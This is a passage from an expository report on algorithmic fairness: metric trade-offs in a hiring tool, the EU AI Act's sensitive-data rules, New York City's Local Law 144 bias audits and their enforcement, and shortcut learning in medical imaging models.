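| All selected | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 84% | 47% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and has equal false positive rates, but it fails demographic parity by 21 points and predictive parity by 37. An employer who knew these figures would have reason to trust its recommendations less for applicants from group B, even though it recommends qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate.

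Better engineering of the cut-offs would not remove the conflict, which follows from the following identity:

(qualified ÷ unqualified) among the selected = (qualified ÷ unqualified) among applicants × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, here 80%, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects, here 10%. The last term is therefore 80/10, or 8, in both groups. For group A, 400/600 × 8 gives 5.33 qualified people for every unqualified one, so 84% of those selected are qualified. For group B, 100/900 × 8 gives 0.89, so 47% are qualified. If the two rates are equal across groups but the groups have different shares of qualified people, predictive parity must fail for any tool that selects some qualified and some unqualified people.

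The provider could aim for predictive parity instead. For 84% of those selected from group B to be qualified, a tool that selected 80 of the group's qualified applicants could select only 15 of its 900 unqualified ones. The false positive rate in group B would then be 1.7%, so an unqualified applicant from group A would be six times as likely to be selected as one from group B. Demographic parity is even harder to combine with the other measures. Selecting 380 people from group B would mean taking at least 280 who are unqualified, so no more than 26% of those selected could be qualified. Even a perfect tool, which selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, would fail demographic parity, because it would select 40% of group A and 10% of group B.

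The appropriate metric depends on the harm. Equal opportunity suits job applications, where the main harm is rejecting a qualified person. In a welfare-fraud check, the false positive rate matters more, because each false positive is an innocent person under investigation. Predictive parity is important where an official reads a score and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone.

Three of the metrics also depend on the labels being right. Suppose that group B has 400 qualified people, but past managers recognised only 100 of them, and the tool learned from the managers' records. It selects 80 of the recognised 100 and, at the 10% rate, 30 of the overlooked 300. Measured against those records, the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in group B, but it actually finds 27.5%. Demographic parity does not use these labels, so the difference between 38% and 17% would still be visible, but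 it would not show whether the managers had been unfair.

According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that the metrics can't all be optimised at once and requires the provider to choose and justify one for each risk. The provider of this tool could honestly report a gap of zero by choosing equal opportunity, while a competitor with the same results could report a gap of 37 points under another metric. The written justification is therefore as important to a regulator as the result.

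### The conditions for using sensitive data

A provider can make these comparisons only if it knows who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, with limited exceptions. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and health, which normally covers disability. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, has a section on gaps in the data needed to measure bias.

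*Article 4a* of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data "exceptionally", to the extent strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias under Article 10. The GDPR continues to apply, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
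- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The old Article 10(5) gave providers of high-risk systems this permission under nearly the same six conditions. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new article and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly covered groups can rely on it only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A hospital can now rely on the article to check a model for bias using data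 on its patients' ethnicity. A company can do the same kind of check on a general-purpose language model that other firms use in their hiring tools. The extension does not require anyone to run such checks.

Extending the permission to deployers is useful because they often hold the data that providers lack. But the ban on access by other parties limits how the two can cooperate. A hospital that relied on this article could apparently not send patients' ethnicity records to the model's provider or to an outside auditor, though it could run the test itself and share only the error rates. The deletion rule also makes retesting harder, because a provider that corrects a bias and deletes the data may have to collect it again, and justify the collection again, to test the next version.

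### Inferred and synthetic attributes

The condition about other data requires a provider to consider alternatives before using sensitive data. One is to infer the attribute, for example by guessing ethnic origin from names and postcodes. Errors in these guesses usually make groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose a tool selects 40% of the majority and 20% of a minority, a gap of 20 points, and guesses about group membership are right for 80% of the people in each group. If the groups are the same size, the people labelled as minority are 80% minority and 20% majority, so the tool selects 24% of them. It selects 36% of those labelled as majority. The measured gap is 12 points, so the tool passes a test with a tolerance of 15 points when it should fail.

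The error is larger when the minority is small. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from the minority, the same method would label 80 minority applicants correctly but would label 180 majority applicants as minority. Fewer than a third of the people in the "minority" sample would belong to the minority. The measured selection rates would be about 34% and 39%, so a gap of 20 points would be measured as less than six.

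A provider could correct the estimate if it knew how often the guesses were wrong, but to learn this it would need the true attribute for at least a sample of people. The correction also assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool penalises unfamiliar names and the provider uses the same names to identify the minority, the provider will pick out the people the tool treats worst, and the measured gap may be too large. Inferring the attribute may not avoid the legal restrictions either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation are sensitive data under the GDPR.

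Synthetic data are artificial records whose attributes the provider knows because it assigned them. The provider could write 500 CVs, give each one two different names and count how often the tool's recommendation changed. These counterfactual pairs could show directly that the tool reacts to names. They would not show how many real applicants the tool wrongly rejects, because real groups may also differ in their schools, postcodes and work histories, any of which can act as a proxy. The provider could instead train a generator on real records to give the artificial applicants realistic histories. But the generator would need real sensitive data to learn from, and it would have the fewest examples of the smallest groups.

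Volunteers could also state their own ethnic origin. Their answers would be more accurate than guesses, but people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer. The alternatives can reveal some large disparities, but they are poor evidence that a disparity is below a tolerance, as the draft standard would require the provider to show.

### Who should make these choices

Choosing between equal opportunity and predictive parity is partly a political decision, and the AI Act leaves much of it to engineers and companies. Xenidis and Fahimi (2025) point out in *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society* that the EU has long used technical standards for product safety, but that the Act is the first law to rely on them for compliance with fundamental rights.

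Davis and Schmidt set out the case for leaving technical details to standards. Legislators can keep the law general while experts fill in the details and revise them as the technology changes. Companies gain legal certainty, and European bodies can draw on international work. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission pointed out that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirements, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

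According to the Commission, a questionnaire launched in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Professor Brent Mittelstadt contributed to the draft on bias on behalf of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

According to Davis and Schmidt, a standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle the question of fairness by itself, but groups with conflicting interests may be unable to agree on an answer. They also warn that a standard may be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. They fault two documents, including the existing CEN-CENELEC specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), for not confronting the disagreement over what bias is.

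The draft avoids being too rigid by letting providers choose and justify their own metrics. But this may not fit well with the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. Two laboratories could reproduce each other's calculation of equal opportunity and still disagree about whether it was the right metric.

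The dispute over transparency began in July 2025, when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work. It argued that the public should know which organisations the experts work for. The standards bodies do not release working documents to outsiders, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of balance, particularly because "independents" may include consultants, whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted disclosed.

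The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission also argued that this applies to a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal, because a draft has no legal effect. Under that reading, people can see the rules once they are cited but get little help in finding out how the drafters chose them. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the committee has made most of its choices by then.

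In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the bodies accountable and that its review of standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her advice is not binding, and the Commission has limited power over the standards bodies in any case because they are private organisations.

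Publishing the committee's minutes would not reveal the choices that each provider makes later. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance which definition of fairness a provider chose or what disparity it considers acceptable. A rejected applicant from group B could read the finished standard and still not know whether the employer's software had met a test of equal opportunity or one of predictive parity.

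## What New York City's hiring audits measure

Employers that use software to screen job applicants in New York City must publish figures on how often it selects people of each sex and race. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Every audit must report the same metric, the impact ratio, whereas the draft European standard lets providers choose a metric.

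### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which reprints the law with the city's rules, defines such a tool as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The rules interpret "substantially" narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

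An employer that weights a software score and a recruiter's rating equally therefore appears to need no audit, but it would need one if it gave the software score 51% of the weight.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains what the law covers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies in the city. Software that searches CV databases or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law would therefore not apply to a system like Facebook's, which showed job advertisements mostly to one sex.

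The employer, not the vendor that built the software, is responsible for the audit, although a vendor may commission one and share it with customers. The audit must be less than a year old. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors.

### The data and the calculation

Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of real applicants the tool has assessed. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead. DCWP lets auditors decide what counts as significant. Its only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain where the data came from.

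Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or race. This avoids guessing errors, but it leaves out everyone who declined to state their sex or race. The summary only has to give the number of these people.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

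In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven race and ethnicity categories, and then for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity, such as Asian women. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability.

Some tools give scores and leave the employer to decide how many people to interview. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men. An employer who interviews only those 20 would interview no women.

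People often compare impact ratios with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from US federal practice on employment discrimination, where a lower ratio is a reason to investigate further. It is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or set any other minimum ratio. One of the city's examples of a valid audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women on a tool that scores "culture fit". The employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

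Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city's first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish the category's size and selection rate. Because the limit is a percentage, they could leave out a group of 51 among the 2,571 applicants in this example, but would have to include a group of four among the 168 in the "culture fit" example.

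### Two tools with the same ratio

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The selection rates are 20% and 17%, a ratio of 0.85. Suppose also that 250 of the women have a career gap. One version of the tool ignores gaps, while the other rejects every woman who has one.

| | Version that ignores gaps | Version that rejects women with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
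| Women without a gap selected | about 128 of 750 (17%) | 170 of 750 (23%) |
| Women with a gap selected | about 42 of 250 (17%) | 0 of 250 (0%) |
| All women selected | 170 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The required figures for men and women are the same in both versions. In the second version, a qualified woman who took two years off to care for a child has no chance of being selected, while a woman without a gap is more likely to be selected than the average man. The vendor could raise the ratio to 1.00 by selecting 200 of the 750 women without gaps and still reject all 250 women with gaps.

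The ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it doesn't measure applicants' qualifications or identify what the tool used to choose them. An auditor who suspected that the tool relied on CV gaps could count selections separately for women with and without them. The rules allow this because they set only minimum requirements. A more direct test would use counterfactual pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap.

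Pooling data can also hide a disparity. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, as long as it contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. According to DCWP, the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. Suppose one employer's tool selects 100 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool select 300 of 1,500 men and 300 of 1,500 women. The pooled ratio is 0.875, and the first employer can publish that figure.

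The rules also do not require any measure of statistical uncertainty. For the 170 women and 200 men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.02. The data are therefore compatible with a ratio well below four-fifths or with no disparity.

### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues investigated how employers responded to the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and invited employers to correct it. They found 18 employers that had published audit reports, 13 that had published notices telling applicants about the software, and only 11 that had published both.

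These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

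Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish favourable results and withhold the rest. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. Losing such a case could cost an employer far more than the maximum fine for using a tool without complying, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

There is some direct evidence of withholding. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. The 386 ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

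The reports also left out about 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% exception, mostly for Indigenous groups. None explained its figures well enough for an applicant to use them. An applicant would also need to know how biased human recruiters are for comparison, but employers do not have to audit them.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026).

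The complaints system may explain part of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know that software assessed them or that the law required an audit of it.

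DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP missed most of these potential violations even though it was reviewing employers that had at least tried to comply. It had taken the 32 names from lists of companies known to have published audits, and did not look for employers that should have published one but hadn't.

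DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review bias audits more closely. But it declined to research why people complain so rarely or to create a process for finding violators without relying on complaints.

Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026. In the autumn, he set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised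 companies to list their automated hiring tools.

These changes address the lack of resources and expertise, but they are not yet evidence that more employers are complying. The definition of a covered tool also remains so narrow that, even if an agency inspected every employer, some would have no duty to audit the same software that others must audit.

### The case for a simple audit

The main argument for these audits is that they are cheap. An auditor needs only the number of applicants and selections in each group, not access to the model, which the vendor may refuse to give. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the auditing firm Eticas has written to automate the process. A small employer could afford an audit like this more easily than an investigation of everything its software had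 learned.

A fixed formula also prevents an employer from trying several metrics and publishing the most flattering one. The earlier tool's gap was zero or 37 points depending on the metric, but a New York audit of it would have to report a ratio of 0.45. The ratio doesn't depend on past managers' judgments of who was qualified.

The auditor also does not need to suspect a particular shortcut. If rejecting women with career gaps reduced the number of women selected from 170 to 120, the ratio would fall to 0.6 whether or not anyone had thought about gaps. The comparison can be powerful when researchers control the data. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's system. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more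 applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended every racial group at the same rate.

Publication can also change behaviour before any regulator acts. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their tools, discuss how they use them and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Dropping the tools might reduce algorithmic bias without reducing discrimination, because the recruiters who replace the software may be biased too.

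The critics' strongest point is that employers and the public cannot infer from a high ratio that a tool is fair or free of shortcuts. A low ratio is still a sound reason to investigate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits may therefore use the same formula on data that are not comparable.

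Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and requiring employers to send reports in a standard format to a public repository. They also suggest a minimum ratio, though they accept that any threshold would be arbitrary. The repository would make missing reports easier to spot, but none of these changes would distinguish the two tools in the career-gap example, because that would require a test of what the software relies on.

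### Rules in other states

States have mostly not copied New York City's audit requirement. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which covers hiring tools, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and debate over narrowing it continued into that year, so employers may end up with different duties from those in the 2024 text.

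California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case. The regulations do not require a yearly audit. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that legislators were considering further requirements for testing and transparency.

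Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notices instead of audits but lets courts consider anti-bias testing, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois has gone further on proxies. Since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, though it has postponed the detailed rules on notifying workers. An impact ratio could help show a discriminatory effect in Illinois, but an investigator would need other evidence that a tool had used postcodes as a proxy.

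## X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

New York's hiring audits can't identify what the software relied on. Medical researchers can often test this more directly because they have the model, the images and the hospital's records. In two well-known cases, such tests showed that X-ray models with respectable scores had mostly learned how hospitals produced the images.

### The hip-fracture model

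*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, taken between 2008 and 2016. Software that read the radiologists' notes labelled 779 of them (3%) as showing fractures. The researchers trained a model on about three-quarters of the images and tested it on images of other patients. Its AUC was 0.78, which is moderately good.

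They then trained similar models to predict 19 other facts from the same images. Five were patient traits, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 concerned hospital processes, such as the scanner or the technician. The models beat chance on all 19, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Most of these facts were also associated with fractures, probably because patients with a suspected fracture take a different route through the hospital. The images therefore contained many possible shortcuts, but this did not show that the fracture model used them.

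To find out, the researchers changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test images labelled as fractures and selected about as many without fractures. They matched each fracture image to the non-fracture image with the most similar recorded details, using each non-fracture image only once. If the two groups have the same mix of scanners, for example, the scanner no longer helps predict which patients have a fracture.

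| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital processes | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). In the invented hospital, matching on the scanner would likewise show whether a model relies on it. Matching would leave 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients from each machine, so the rule "portable means diseased" would be right for 100 of the 200 patients, while a model that detects disease from the lungs would still be right for about 170.

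Matched tests are generally harder, but not every model fails them. Badgeley and colleagues also tested an Australian hip-fracture model built by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less strict. The Australian model was also trained on twice as many images as the New York model and used an enlarged, detailed view of the hip joint. The New York model was deliberately simple and used images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased the fracture lines. The New York model's failure is therefore strong evidence about that model but weak evidence about fracture detection in general.

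Matching has three weaknesses. It covers only variables the hospital recorded, and a tester who had matched on age and sex alone would have cleared the New York model. It also discards most of the data, here cutting 5,970 test images to 411. Finally, it removes legitimate information along with shortcuts. A recent fall is a good reason to suspect a fracture, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 does not prove the model is faulty. The patient traits may not even have caused this drop, because matching on them also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners.

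### Predicting the diagnosis without the image

A simpler check is to train a model to predict the label from metadata alone (the recorded facts about each image) and compare its score with the image model's. Badgeley and colleagues did this using only facts available when the X-ray was taken. The hospital-process variables alone gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model, and adding the image did not help. They also cite a study of laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, which found that for 68% of the tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

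A high metadata score is a warning that an image model could do well without detecting the disease. Developers can calculate the score with very little work before they train the model. But it describes the data, so it can't show that a particular model uses the shortcut, and the image may not even reveal the relevant fact. A low score is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't cover facts that nobody recorded.

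*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) addresses the problem of visibility with a method called G-AUDIT. For each recorded attribute, it measures how much the attribute helps predict the label and how easily a model can detect the attribute in the image. Attributes that score high on both are the first to test for in the finished model. In the invented hospital, the scanner would rank first.

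Such information, like a doctor having marked the order as urgent, may improve the predictions of a model that works alone. But a radiologist who already knows it may count the same evidence twice when reading the model's output. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this problem by combining the image model's score with the patient traits as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both. The loss was small, and the simulation involved no radiologists.

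### The COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had trained them on COVID-19 images from one source and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the image, predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own models in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, so their results concern the method and not the original models.

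The first dataset combined 408 X-rays, mostly of COVID-19 patients, from scientific articles and websites with 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. The second was meant to be cleaner because both groups of images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 1,596 COVID-19 images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 others came from one hospital and were taken in a different period.

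They tested each model on new images from its own dataset and then on images from the other one. The AUC of the model trained on the first dataset fell from 0.992 on its own images to 0.76 on the other dataset's, and the second model's fell from 0.995 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. Taking both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

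DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the fall. Simpler models did not generalise any better, so model complexity did not explain it. The other possible cause was a difference in labelling. Published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish images were labelled from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs may have looked normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

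To identify the shortcuts, the researchers used heat maps of the pixels that influenced the output and a second AI system that redrew negative images to look positive and vice versa. Both methods highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side and the edges of the image. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

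The swap raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. It lowered the estimate for the positive image only to about 99%, so that image must have contained other evidence, real or spurious. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the odds more than 600-fold, although the model still classified the patient as negative. These edits are the study's most direct evidence, and they show that the model used the markers and the position of the shoulders in those images, but not how much of its overall accuracy depended on them.

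These models probably did not harm patients. According to the researchers' computer science school, at least one of the original models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for treatment (Allen School, 2021). DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Later work supports the view that the data were at fault. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast could each distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models.

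### What a test at another site can miss

External testing, as in the COVID-19 study, means training a model at some sites, freezing it, and measuring its performance at a site that contributed no training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had already applied this method to 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. Its models could identify an image's hospital and used this to predict disease, so their performance at new hospitals was inconsistent.

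The main advantage of external testing is that nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. However, it exposes the shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the disease doesn't hold at the new site. In the Spanish dataset, 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of the others. In the first dataset the difference ran the other way, with 26% in the mainly COVID-19 source and 40% in the other. A model that learned from the Spanish data to associate front-to-back views with COVID-19 would therefore do worse on the first dataset, and the test would expose the shortcut.

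A model that relied on patients' sex could pass an external test, because the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the COVID-19 source in both datasets. Treating male patients as slightly more likely to have COVID-19 would make the model a little more accurate at both sites, and this gain would look like success in the external test. DeGrave and colleagues showed that this was technically possible. Models trained to recognise sex or the direction of the view still did so in the other dataset, with AUCs of at least 0.949.

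They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at the new site and shortcuts shared by both sites could explain part of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest those shortcuts explained. A good external result supports the claim that a model works at that site and others like it, but does not establish that the model detects the disease.

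### Reversing the link in the same recordings

Testing at a new hospital changes many things at once. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the test recordings the same and gives some more weight than others, which changes only the link between the diagnosis and the way staff made the recording. In the invented hospital, a tester could weight the 100 unusual patients (diseased on the fixed scanner or healthy on the portable one) to make up 90% of the score. The portable rule's accuracy would then fall from 90% to 10%, while a model with 85% accuracy in each of the four groups would stay at 85%.

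The researchers first tried this on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with a shortcut they had created. An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference, and software can recalculate the same recording for a different one. They produced three versions of each recording this way. They then trained one classifier on data in which a particular reference usually accompanied an abnormal diagnosis, and a control classifier on data without that link. When they reversed the link in the test data, the first classifier's AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.22, while the control's did not fall.

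They also changed only the reference of each recording and counted how often the diagnosis changed. The versions of a recording are counterfactual pairs. The patient and the brain activity are identical, so any change in the diagnosis must come from the reference. The first classifier changed its diagnosis for 44.5% of recordings, and the control, which had never learned the shortcut, did so for 13.8%. Without the control, a tester would have attributed all of the first classifier's changes to the shortcut, even though some changes occur without it.

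The results were less clear on real data. The researchers took 8,888 heart recordings (ECGs) from two devices at one site, where 82% of the recordings from one device were normal but only 29% from the other. They tested classifiers built on two existing models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. Reversing the link between device and diagnosis lowered the ECGFounder classifier's AUC by 0.023 more than its control's, and the CLEF-Small classifier's by 0.060 more. The ECGFounder classifier therefore relied less on the device, even though the device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's internal representation than from CLEF-Small's. For a pair of devices with almost no link to the diagnosis, the method correctly found no reliance.

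PhysioTRACE also tries to remove the part of the representation that carries the shortcut. It accepts the removal only if it works better than removing random parts and lowers ordinary accuracy by no more than a preset tolerance. For ECGFounder, the removal eliminated 91% of the extra loss and lowered AUC by 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it eliminated 63% but lowered AUC by 0.039, well over the tolerance of 0.01, so the method rejected it. The removed part evidently also carried information about the heart.

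The method works only for recording conditions that someone has thought to record, and it needs access to the model's internal representation. Even then, much of what looks like reliance on the device may be reliance on which patients the hospital recorded on it, and when. A classifier given only each patient's age and sex and the year of the recording lost 0.061 more than its control, about as much as the CLEF-Small classifier.

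### Removing a known shortcut

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of preventing a model from learning a shortcut its developers know about. In one experiment, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. In another, the model had to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise, again tied to the diagnosis in 95% of the training images.

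The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the model the rare combinations more often during training. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the shortcut from the model's internal representation, and penalises the model when the classifier succeeds. Splitting divides the representation into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens measured this dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information.

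The hardest test reversed the link, so that 95% of the images showed the combinations that had been rare in training. The table gives the AUCs for this test and for eye scans without the filter.

| Method | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed | Eye scans, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
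| Splitting by distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Splitting by mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

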